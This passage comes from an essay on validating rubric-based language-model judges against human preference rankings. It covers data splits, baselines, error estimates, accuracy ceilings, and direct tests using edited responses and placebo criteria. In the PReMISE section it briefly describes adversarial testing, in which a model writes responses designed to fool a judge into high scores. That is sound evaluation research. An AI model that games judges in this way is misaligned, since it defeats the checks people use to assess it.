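To support even the limited claim, researchers should keep all the responses to a prompt in the same set, either training or test. If they split the pairs at random instead, the training set may show that people prefer A to B and B to C, while the test set includes the pair A and C. The same pair can also appear in both sets if several people ranked it. A score with six weights can't memorise much of this overlap, but one with 87 weights can exploit more of it, and a fine-tuned judge more still.

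Cao and colleagues don't say whether they split the data by prompt. This matters most for MT-Bench, where accuracy rose by 16.5 points, the largest gain on any source with human labels. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a random split of its 3,100 usable pairs would put nearly every question on both sides. The gain may also be large because several strong judges started close to chance on this source.

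Which data researchers need to hold out can depend on what they want to show. To show that the score predicts other people's rankings, they have to hold out people as well as prompts. To show that it predicts rankings of a new language model's responses, they have to hold out all the responses from at least one model.

The held-out rankings must also not be used to select the criteria. Cao and colleagues ensured this in the rubric experiment by choosing the six attributes from the training data alone. Trying 20 rubrics on the held-out rankings and reporting the best would break this rule.

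Finally, the accuracy needs a stronger baseline than guessing, which gives 50% and is easy to beat. Response length is a better one because it is easy to compute and often predicts people's choices. People sometimes favor longer responses and sometimes shorter ones, so researchers should use the training data to decide which to predict. Another essential baseline is the same judge choosing between the responses without a rubric, because if it does equally well, the criteria have added nothing to the prediction.

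### The invented study's results

For each of the 100 held-out prompts in the invented study of practical advice, the researchers draw one of the three people's rankings at random and compare its six pairs with the score. This gives 600 pairs.

| Invented data | Pairs predicted correctly | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 408 of 600 | 68% |
| Same judge without a rubric | 402 of 600 | 67% |
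| Always choose the longer response | 378 of 600 | 63% |

If the 600 pairs were independent, the standard error of the 68% would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 600) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. But the pairs are not independent. Each response appears in three of the six pairs for its prompt, so one person's unusual dislike of response A can make the score wrong three times. If this clustering halves the effective sample to 300, the standard error is 2.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 73%.

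Halving is an assumption for the example. With real data, the researchers can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing 100 prompts at random from the 100, with replacement, and recomputing the accuracy each time. They should draw whole prompts so that each prompt's six pairs stay together. Putting all 1,800 individual preferences into the formula would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too small because there are still only 100 prompts.

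The difference in accuracy between the score and a baseline comes from the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose the score and the length rule choose differently on 150 pairs, and the score is right on 90 of them and the length rule on the other 60. The difference in accuracy is (90 − 60) / 600, or 5 points. Its standard error is about 2.0 points for independent pairs and 2.9 with the clustering, so the 95% interval is −0.6 to 10.6 points. The score is probably more accurate than the length rule, but this isn't certain because the interval includes zero.

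The comparison with the judge alone is much less favorable. Suppose the rubric score and the judge alone choose differently on 90 pairs, with the rubric score right on 48 and the judge alone right on 42. The rubric score's advantage is 1 point, with an interval of −3.4 to 5.4, so the six criteria could be helping or hurting the prediction. If the true difference is 1 point, the researchers would need about 2,000 held-out prompts for that difference to be twice its standard error.

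A standard error of 2.7 points also means that trying many rubrics and choosing the highest-scoring one will tend to overstate its accuracy. If 20 equally good rubrics had independent errors of this size, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points more accurate than it is. Rubrics tested on the same pairs make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller in practice, but it could still easily exceed the 1-point advantage here.

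### How accurate the score could be

Suppose two people who rank the same responses agree on 74% of the pairs. A score could match one person's rankings on more than 74% of the pairs, because the other person's choices have their own quirks and noise. A score that reaches 68% may therefore be further from the best achievable result than the six-point gap suggests.

For one pair, let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular response. Two people drawn at random agree if both choose it or both reject it:

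agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible prediction for an unknown person is the popular response, which is right with probability q. To compare the two quantities, let d = 2q − 1, the size of the majority's lead. Then

agreement = (1 + d²) / 2

best accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Average agreement of 74% means that the average of d² is 0.48, but the best possible accuracy depends on the average of d. Since d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. The average of d is therefore between 0.48 and 0.69, so the best possible accuracy is between 74% and about 85%.

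The lower limit applies if everyone agrees on 48% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, where no score can do better than chance. The upper limit applies if the majority is about 85% on every pair. The score's 68% is 18 points above guessing, which is about three quarters of the possible improvement in the first case and about half in the second.

In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, the intended order matched a single lawyer's choice more often (66.9%) than two lawyers agreed with each other (55.3%). At that level of agreement, no prediction can be expected to match a single lawyer's choice more than 66.3% of the time, so the intended order did about as well as possible, allowing for sampling error.

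More people per pair can narrow the range, but adding a third person to two doesn't help. If a share q of people prefer one item in a pair, the chance that two people agree is 1 − 2q(1 − q), and the chance that three all agree is 1 − 3q(1 − q). Averaged over pairs, both depend only on the average of q(1 − q), so the rate at which two people agree already determines the rate at which three do. Researchers need at least four people per pair to learn more about how the size of the majority varies between pairs.

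The ceiling also depends on what the score predicts. If the target is the majority choice of three people, their individual differences partly cancel, and the same 74% agreement gives a ceiling between 74% and about 94%. If the score may use information about who is choosing, the ceiling is how consistently that person would repeat their choices, which could be higher than either figure.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with simulated raters. A language model played 14 personas, such as a child and a professor, and rated 2,000 prompt-and-response pairs. A second model predicted these ratings from the scores of ten judges, each with its own rubric. It explained 57.5% of the variance in ratings from one randomly chosen persona per item, and 69.5% when the target was the average of all 14. The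 judges were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a more predictable target.

### Ranking systems and ranking responses

Some studies average the scores of each system's responses and report how well the resulting ranking of systems matches the ranking from human preferences. This rank correlation can be close to 1 even when pair accuracy is modest, because averaging over prompts removes most of the errors on individual responses.

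In an invented example, people prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of prompts. A score also favors A on 60% of prompts, but independently of which response people prefer. Its pair accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, barely better than guessing. Yet over 100 prompts, there is about a 97% chance that people favor A on most of them, and the same chance that the score does, so the chance that both rank A first is about 95%. If several systems differ by this much or more, the score will usually rank them in the same order as people do. It may do so only because the better systems write longer responses.

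The small number of systems adds to the problem. With four systems, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human order perfectly, and with three the chance is 1 in 6. More prompts make each system's average more precise, but they don't add systems to compare.

A rank correlation over many varied systems is suitable evidence for choosing a system. Selecting the best of 16 responses to one prompt, as Go and colleagues did, requires evidence of pair accuracy within prompts, since all 16 may come from the same system.

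## Why predicting rankings does not validate the criteria

A score that is a weighted sum of verdicts can be excellent at predicting held-out rankings of what people prefer, even if the verdicts do not measure the criteria they are named after.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) comes close to making this inference. It describes a test of emotional support in which a judge scores conversations on nine dimensions. As a "construct-validity check", four other language models rated the overall support in 50 conversations without seeing the rubric. Their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.748 with the average of the nine dimensions, and the paper argues from this that the rubric measures more than the original judge's taste in style. That may be right, if the four raters don't share that taste. But the check can't show that the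 judge distinguished any one dimension from another, because shuffling the names of the nine dimensions would leave their average, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

### Two counterexamples

In this invented example, researchers hold out 1,000 pairs of responses. Each pair has one response over 300 words and one under 300, and people prefer the longer one in 700 pairs.

The researchers ask a judge whether each response cites a source, but the judge returns 1 for anything over 300 words and 0 for anything shorter. A score based on this verdict always picks the longer response, which humans prefer in 70% of pairs, so its pair accuracy is 70%. Suppose exactly one response in each pair cites a source, and it is the longer one in half of the pairs. Then half of the judge's 2,000 verdicts are wrong, which is no better than chance. If the shorter response were the one that cited a source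 in every pair, all 2,000 verdicts would be wrong, but the pair accuracy would still be 70% as long as the human preferences were the same.

Another judge checks whether each response states uncertainty, and its verdict always matches the human label. One response in each pair states uncertainty. This doesn't affect which response people prefer, and they choose the one that states uncertainty in 500 pairs.

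| Invented data | Verdicts that match human labels | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Cites a source", judged by length | 50% | 70% |
| "States uncertainty", judged correctly | 100% | 50% |

A researcher who kept whichever criterion better predicted human rankings would keep the one that doesn't measure what it claims to. "States uncertainty" may still be worth requiring, for instance in medical advice, whether or not people rank responses higher for it. Elhassan and colleagues warn that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can decide which response wins, even when clinicians are choosing.

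Real judges are probably less crude than the one that measures length, but they do follow surface features. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges picked the answer people had labeled better only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. On ordinary responses, where good answers often look good too, a judge that follows surface features could appear to judge well.

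People's habits can also hide a judge's misreading of a criterion. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between responses from language models with web search. In a logistic model of those choices, citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. If a judge were supposed to check whether citations support the claims but returned 1 whenever it saw a citation, these choices would hardly expose the mistake, because the users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

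Rankings can reveal an error in a judge's verdict only if the people doing the ranking care about what the judge got wrong. An error that one group's rankings don't reveal might therefore show up in another's. According to *SciArena* (2025), users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer citations in total and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list.

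### Swapping the names

A more general argument needs no assumption about what the judge does. In the invented study of practical advice, verdicts on "states the main risk" have a weight of 1.0 and verdicts on "names a concrete next step" 0.8. Suppose someone swaps the names of these two columns after all the verdicts are collected, but leaves the numbers unchanged. Every response keeps its score because the formula doesn't use the names, so pair accuracy on the held-out prompts stays at 68%.

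The researchers would now report that people care most about a concrete next step, with exactly the same accuracy. There are 720 ways to assign the six names to the six columns, and all of them give 68%, so the accuracy can't be used to tell which assignment is correct.

It can't even show that the columns are the right units. Call the two verdicts m_1 and m_2. Then

1.0 · m_1 + 0.8 · m_2 = 0.9 · (m_1 + m_2) + 0.1 · (m_1 − m_2)

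The right-hand side makes the same predictions from two different quantities: the number of the two criteria that the response meets, weighted 0.9, and the difference between the verdicts, weighted only 0.1. Someone could describe the first quantity as general helpfulness and say that people care about little else. Held-out accuracy is the same under this description and the original one, so it can't show which is right.

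### The names in the judge's prompt

The obvious objection is that the column names aren't arbitrary. The column is called "states the main risk" because the researchers asked the judge whether the response states the main risk, and swapping the names afterwards ignores this.

The wording of the prompt is evidence of what the verdicts mean, but the researchers had this evidence before they collected any rankings, and accurately predicting the rankings adds nothing to it. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the judge follows the wording, which is the point in question.

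Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), measured how much the wording matters. They took eight datasets in which people had scored texts on a total of 34 criteria, such as coherence, surprise and logical correctness. Models scored the same texts with increasingly detailed instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's scores had these average correlations with the human scores:

| Instructions to GPT-4-Turbo | Correlation with human scores |
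|---|---|
| Rate the quality, with no criterion | 0.414 |
| The criterion's name only | 0.468 |
| Name, definition and a description of each score | 0.469 |

Asking the model about quality in general produced most of its best agreement with human scores on the specific criteria. Naming the criterion added 0.054, and defining it added almost nothing. Murugadoss and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model and is computed without instructions. On criteria such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores.

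These are averages over models from 2024, and current judges may follow definitions more closely. Some of the overlap must also be real, since a fluent summary is often coherent too. The results still show that a judge can agree with people's scores on a named criterion even when the name has little effect on the judge's scores.

A judge's scores on different traits can correlate because the traits really overlap or because of a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judges scored essays on several traits. The raw correlations between a judge's trait scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but these alone are not evidence of a halo effect, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical model removed such differences between essays, the average correlation was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. The comparison with human raters reversed when both scored the same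 kind of essay on the same traits, so these results don't mean that judges are more prone to a halo effect than people.

### Why weights are not values

Errors in the verdicts can move weight from a criterion people care about to one they don't, so the weights may not reflect what people value. Fitting to more rankings doesn't correct this.

Take two invented criteria with graded human labels h_1 and h_2. Each has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. People's opinion Y of a response depends only on the first:

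Y = 1 · h_1 + 0 · h_2

The judge is perfect on the second criterion, so m_2 = h_2. On the first it makes random errors with a variance of 1, so m_1 = h_1 + error, and the variance of m_1 is 2. With unlimited data, linear regression of Y on the verdicts finds the weights that solve

2 · w_1 + 0.6 · w_2 = 1

0.6 · w_1 + 1 · w_2 = 0.6

The numbers on the left are the variances of the verdicts and the covariance between them, and those on the right are the covariances of the verdicts with Y. The solution is

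w_1 = 0.64 / 1.64 ≈ 0.39

w_2 = 0.60 / 1.64 ≈ 0.37

The true effects are 1 and 0, but the weights are nearly equal. The regression gives weight to m_2 because m_2 contains information about h_1 that is missing from the noisy verdict. If the error variance were above about 1.07, the criterion that people don't care about would get the larger weight.

These weights are the right ones for prediction. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a score with the fitted weights has a pair accuracy of about 78.5%, while a score with the true effects, 1 and 0, as weights uses only m_1 and has a pair accuracy of 75%. Someone comparing the two by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the fitted weights, even though they misdescribe what people value.

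Leaving a criterion out of the rubric has the same effect as measuring it with unlimited error. If the study omitted the first criterion, w_2 would be 0.6, even though the judge measures the second criterion perfectly. In the same way, "explains technical terms" could get a large weight from the rankings of people who simply like long responses.

Yes-or-no verdicts and the logistic model of pairs would give different numbers, but weight can move between correlated criteria in the same way. To correct for this shift, researchers need to know how large the judge's errors are. The rankings alone don't contain this information, but researchers could estimate the errors from human labels on a sample of responses.

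### Different rubrics with similar accuracy

In real data, rubrics that differ greatly in other respects can predict preferences about equally well. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, May 2026) audited rubrics from six methods. Four of them (Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from people's preferences, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The sixth is the paper's own method, also called PReMISE. It has a language model list the differences between preferred and rejected responses, then merges similar ones into criteria.

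The audit has four parts, which they call axes:

- Structural adequacy is whether each criterion is well formed. Three models check that it covers a single behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, is concrete, has a clear scope and needs nothing beyond the prompt and response to assess.
- Reliability covers agreement among three judges, and the stability of one judge's answers over five runs and five paraphrases of each criterion.
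- Preference fit includes accuracy on preferences. It also includes applicability, the average share of a rubric's criteria that apply to a given prompt.
- Adversarial robustness is how hard it is to get a high score while violating the point of a criterion.

To test adversarial robustness, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote 500 responses per criterion, each designed to score well while violating the criterion's intent. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10. Mistral-Large-3 then labeled each response that had scored at least 7 as genuine or an exploit, without seeing its score. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all attacks that scored at least 7 and were labeled exploits.

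Roy and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. First, three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B) read the rubric and chose between two responses, on up to 3,000 held-out pairs from each of four datasets. Second, DeepSeek-V3 scored each response on each criterion, and the researchers used cross-validated logistic regression to fit weights for the criteria to the preferences. The second method is closer to the design at issue here.

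| Rubric | Accuracy, judge chooses | Accuracy, fitted weights | Applicability | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.5% | 61.4% | 63% | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 63.7% | 3% | 30% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 65.7% | 40% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 69.5% | 75% | 44% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 66.5% | 82% | 33% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 66.5% | 58% | 46% |
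| PReMISE, selected for preference | 68.6% | 68.5% | 34% | 43% |
| PReMISE, rewritten against exploits | 64.8% | 66.4% | 55% | 30% |

When the judges chose, accuracy stayed between 64.8% and 68.7%, averaged over the four datasets. The Verified Fool Rate, averaged the same way, ranged from 30% to 52%. Applicability on UltraFeedback ranged from 3% to 82%.

The cleanest comparison is between the versions of PReMISE before and after Roy and colleagues edited its criteria to block exploits, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward. The Verified Fool Rate fell from 46.4% to 29.9%, while accuracy with fitted weights went from 66.5% to 66.4%. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the edited criteria.

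The judges also did about as well without a rubric. DeepSeek-V3 often failed to give a usable answer without one in one of the two prompt formats. In the other five combinations of judge and format, average accuracy was 68.7% without a rubric and between 65.1% and 68.7% with the rubrics. UltraFeedback's preference labels come from an AI system, so the three datasets with human choices are a better test. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on those datasets, when it simply chose a response, was 63.1% without a rubric and between 62.3% and 63.9% with one.

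On UltraFeedback, fewer than one of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied to the average prompt. DeepSeek-V3 still chose the preferred response 81.9% of the time with this rubric, compared with 82.0% without a rubric, presumably because it relied on its own sense of which response was better. With fitted weights, Auto-Rubric's accuracy on the same dataset was 70.5%, which is high for criteria that mostly don't apply. It was still about ten points below the rubrics from AgentEval, CritiQ and AutoRule, so the choice of criteria matters more when the weights are fitted.

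Roy and colleagues produced the version selected for preference through a step much like the choice between "cites a source" and "states uncertainty". They kept a criterion only if the preferred response scored higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. This raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the judges chose, but it doesn't test whether the judge applied the remaining criteria correctly. They also say their method isn't meant for criteria that should override preferences, such as safety requirements.

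Agreement among judges did not show that the criteria were valid either. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, three judges agreed closely on the Inverse Constitutional AI criteria (alpha of 0.805), yet 68.7% of the attacks succeeded.

The Verified Fool Rate is also limited because it depends on the attacker and on the model that checks for exploits. Three people labeled 42 responses that had scored at least 7, and their majority agreed with 16 of the checking model's 22 exploit labels (72.7%). Somewhat more reassuringly, they labeled 19 of the 25 attack responses in this sample as exploits.

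A low rate doesn't establish that the judge measures the criterion well, either, because the criterion may be too vague to violate clearly or may apply too rarely to attack easily. One of the PReMISE criteria requires claims to rest on reported evidence, which gives the attacker something definite to fake, such as citations and technical vocabulary with no evidence behind them. People seldom write responses to fool a judge, so a rate of 46% under attack doesn't mean that 46% of ordinary verdicts are wrong. The rates show how far a verdict can depart from a criterion's intent, and that accuracy on preferences barely reflects this gap.

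### Drift towards general preference

A judge may have the right criterion and still tend to favour the response that people generally like. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested this with choices that users of the LMArena website made between responses to creative and everyday requests.

Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4o each request and its two responses, but not the user's choice. GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favor the first response and another that would favor the second. For example, one user might want detail and another brevity. The judge then received one set and had to pick the response that fit it. The criteria agreed with the user's actual choice in half of the tests and opposed it in the other half. A judge that applied only the criteria should do about equally well in both halves. The results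 below are for topics that they kept out of training.

| Judge | Criteria favor the user's choice | Criteria favor the other response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned for this task | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Jia and colleagues tested eight general models, and all eight did worse when the criteria opposed the user's choice. Jia and colleagues think training had taught the models what most people prefer, and that this biased the models' answers even when the instructions specified something else.

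Another explanation is that the rejected responses had fewer real merits, so GPT-4o's criteria fitted them less well. No person checked independently which response fitted which criteria. The fine-tuned model's results are some evidence against this explanation, because it found the right answer about equally often in both cases, but it may have learned GPT-4o's tendencies from its training data. The drift is also modest. Qwen3-4B picked the other response in 78.6% of the opposed cases. Without any criteria, it matched the user's choice 59.5% of the time, so it must have followed the criteria in most of those cases.

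The hidden consensus that Cao and colleagues found also suggests that judges' overall preferences have a limited influence on their answers about attributes. Judges who preferred different responses agreed on attributes only six percentage points less often than judges who preferred the same one. If overall preference decided those answers, the gap should be far larger.

Even a small drift is awkward for validation by rankings, because it can improve the prediction. Return to the invented judge of "states uncertainty", which has a pair accuracy of 50%. Suppose it now ignores the criterion in a random 20% of pairs and picks a response that people prefer 70% of the time, regardless of which response states uncertainty. Its pair accuracy becomes

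0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

The share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that states uncertainty has fallen from 100% to 90%. The judge is now worse at its task but predicts the rankings more accurately.

### When prediction counts as evidence

Predicting rankings still provides some evidence about a criterion. If the verdicts on "states the main risk" are right, and people want to know the main risk, the verdicts should help to predict rankings. Cronbach and Meehl would include this expected relation in a nomological network, and finding it should raise a researcher's confidence in the verdicts, at least a little.

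How much it should do so depends on how likely the same result would be if the verdicts measured something else. In an invented case, a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a judge recognises the main risk and that it only reacts to length. If the judge recognises the risk, there is an 80% chance that its verdicts will predict the held-out rankings well. If it reacts to length, the chance is 70%, because people often like long responses. After a good result, the probability that the judge recognises the risk is

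0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

The result has changed the probability by three percentage points. Now suppose the researcher uses only pairs of nearly equal length, and a judge that reacts to length has a 20% chance of predicting those well. The same good result then raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. This assumes that length is the only alternative explanation, which is rarely true.

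Prediction is even more informative when the expected result depends on the criterion's name. Stating the main risk should matter a lot to someone about to pay a deposit and hardly at all to someone choosing a film, even if some of the film recommendations mention a drawback. Naming a concrete next step might matter in both cases. Before looking at the rankings, researchers could write down that verdicts on the risk will predict choices about deposits but not about films. If they find this, swapping the names of the two columns of verdicts would make a difference. The accuracy would stay the same, but the column now called "names a concrete next step" would fail to predict choices about films, although researchers would expect a criterion with that name to predict them.

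The researchers would need to check this for each criterion, since a good result for the whole score could come from the other five criteria. They would also need to check the usual baselines, length and the judge's own choice, because either might show the same pattern.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If verdicts on the main risk don't predict choices about deposits, the verdicts may be wrong, or people may care less about the risk than the researchers assumed. There may have been no reason to expect "states uncertainty" to affect rankings, in which case an accuracy of 50% is no evidence against the verdicts.

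Even when a prediction of this kind succeeds, other explanations remain possible. A judge that returns 1 for any warning, relevant or not, could produce the same pattern if people like warnings when money is at stake and ignore them when choosing a film. To rule that out, researchers have to test the verdicts directly, for instance by changing which risk a response mentions and checking whether the verdict changes.

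## Testing whether a verdict tracks its criterion

To test directly whether a verdict tracks its criterion, researchers can compare it with human labels, edit responses so that the right verdict changes, compare verdicts on different criteria, or change the text of the criterion. These tests can refute different claims about a judge, so a judge that passes one may fail another.

### Human labels on a random sample

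The simplest claim to test is that a judge applies a criterion to a particular set of responses as a particular group of people would. Researchers draw a random sample of those responses, ask people from that group to label the sample, and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Low sensitivity or specificity refutes the claim.

The sample should be random because a judge's error rate depends on which responses are sampled. If researchers label only the responses on which several judges disagreed, they will probably overstate how often each judge is wrong, and they will miss the errors that all the judges share. But a simple random sample is inefficient when one verdict is rare. If a judge returns 1 on 5% of responses, a random sample of 400 will include only about 20 responses with that verdict. Researchers can instead draw 200 responses at random from each verdict, as long as they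 weight the 1s by 0.05 and the 0s by 0.95 when they combine the results.

The people who label the responses shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because a confident explanation could sway them. Where possible, they also shouldn't know which system wrote each response.

Researchers need enough labels on each criterion to estimate how accurately the judge applies it. In an invented sample of 400 responses, 280 state the main risk and the judge's sensitivity is 0.40. The standard error of that sensitivity is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 280), or 0.029, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.46. With only 50 responses, about 35 would state the risk, and the interval would widen to about 0.24 to 0.56. A budget of 400 labels split evenly across six criteria and four systems leaves about 17 labels for each combination.

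### Edited responses

Comparing a judge's verdicts with labels shows how often the judge is wrong, but not which features of a response affect its verdicts. To find out, researchers can edit a response so that it no longer meets the criterion, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes. They can also edit features that shouldn't matter and check that the verdict stays the same. This comes close to testing what Borsboom and colleagues consider central to validity, which is whether differences in the attribute being measured cause differences in the measurement.

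The tests need both relevant and irrelevant edits. A judge that always returns 1 passes every test that uses only irrelevant edits, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit passes every test that uses only relevant ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) used both kinds of edit. The criterion was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. A language model edited sentences that matched their evidence. Seven types of edit were meant to make the sentence overclaim, for example by removing a hedge or changing "some" to "all". Five other types, such as reordering clauses, were meant to leave the claim unchanged. A model from another family checked that the facts hadn't changed.

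Three annotators then judged whether either sentence in each of the 478 pairs claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the majority judgment matched the edit's intended effect. They also dropped any type of edit on which average pairwise agreement between annotators was below 75%. This left 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones.

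Both types of irrelevant edit that made sentences longer failed the agreement test. At first, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after the researchers blocked such phrases, one annotator often thought an explanatory aside changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Without the human labels, a judge that reacted to these edits would have looked wrong.

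Seven judges graded the sentences. For each judge, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off that turned the grades into verdicts and kept at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after irrelevant edits. The table gives averages over the seven judges.

| Edit | Pairs | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 31 | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring field | 25 | Yes | 44.5% |
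| Conditions removed | 33 | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | 26 | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 34 | Yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 49 | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 48 | Yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | 22 | No | 8.4% |
| More formal style | 54 | No | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | 20 | No | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. All seven judges changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) than when it made the wording stronger (26.2%). The difference of 12.1 percentage points has a 95% interval of 5.2 to 18.9. A test that only used stronger quantifiers to make claims cover more cases would therefore have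 overstated these judges' performance.

The judges are mostly small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better than 31.9%. A judge may also have changed its grade without crossing the cut-off. But some of the changes may be noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time when it graded it again. However, its verdict changed after only 8.3% of irrelevant edits, so noise probably explains little of its 56.1%. Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but later acknowledge that they haven't measured this.

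In the invented study of practical advice, suppose a response says "you could lose the deposit to someone who doesn't own the flat", and the judge returns 1 for "states the main risk". Researchers could try these edits:

- Delete the sentence. The verdict should change to 0.
- Delete a different sentence of about the same length. The verdict should stay at 1.
- Replace the sentence with a warning about noisy neighbors. The verdict should change to 0.
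- State the risk of fraud less directly. The verdict should stay at 1 if people agree that the response still states it.

The warning about neighbors would expose a judge that returns 1 for any warning, a possibility that the rankings of advice about deposits and films could not rule out. Deleting an unrelated sentence tests whether the judge is reacting to the shorter length. These tests don't measure the judge's error rate on ordinary responses, because researchers choose the edits and real responses may rarely differ in those ways.

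### Whether different criteria get different verdicts

A halo effect could make a judge give much the same verdicts on "states the main risk" and "names a concrete next step". In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed checking for this kind of problem by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two measures of the same trait should correlate, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more with each other than with measures of different traits, which is discriminant evidence.

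A rubric's criteria can serve as the traits, and the judge and people can serve as the methods. The table gives invented correlations for two judges.

| Invented correlations | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on risk, human label on risk | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Verdict on next step, human label on next step | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Verdict on risk, human label on next step | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Verdict on next step, human label on risk | 0.25 | 0.39 |
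| Verdicts on risk and next step | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Human labels on risk and next step | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Judge B barely distinguishes risk from the next step. Its verdicts on risk correlate with the labels on risk at 0.42, which alone could pass for modest support, but its verdicts on the next step correlate with those same labels at 0.39. The last row matters because a correlation of 0.90 between the verdicts would be no problem if people's labels on the two criteria also correlated at 0.90.

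*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for discriminant evidence in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared responses with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93.

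This is a warning sign, but the study compared only the judges' own scores. It has no equivalent of the last row of the invented table, so we can't tell how much of the similarity was really in the responses. The judges also scored all five criteria in a single reply, which may encourage a halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues had them score each criterion separately, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the systems stayed much the same.

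They also tested how well the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict. They fitted a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and reported the share of variance left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
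| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges didn't follow the rubric. That may be true, but the instructions also told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the request at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would weight the criteria differently from request to request, so a single formula for all requests would leave some variance unexplained. The researchers also recorded a judge's answer as no preference when a program couldn't extract it, which adds noise.

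A halo effect alone does not easily explain the two findings either. If one overall impression determined all five scores, those scores should predict the overall verdict well. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, they predicted almost none of it, so noise or unreadable answers may be a better explanation. These models are older, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

### Placebo criteria

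Researchers can also keep the responses fixed and give the judge a different criterion, or an irrelevant one such as "mentions a color". This can change both the verdicts and their accuracy, unlike swapping two column names afterwards. The test could refute the claim that the verdicts depend on the wording of the criterion.

Suppose a judge's verdicts on "states the main risk" match human labels on 85% of responses, and the human labels for that criterion match those for "names a concrete next step" on 55%. Researchers then give the judge the next-step criterion but still compare its verdicts with the human labels for risk. If the verdicts track the new criterion, agreement should fall to roughly 55%. If agreement stays near 85%, the criterion's wording has little effect on the verdicts.

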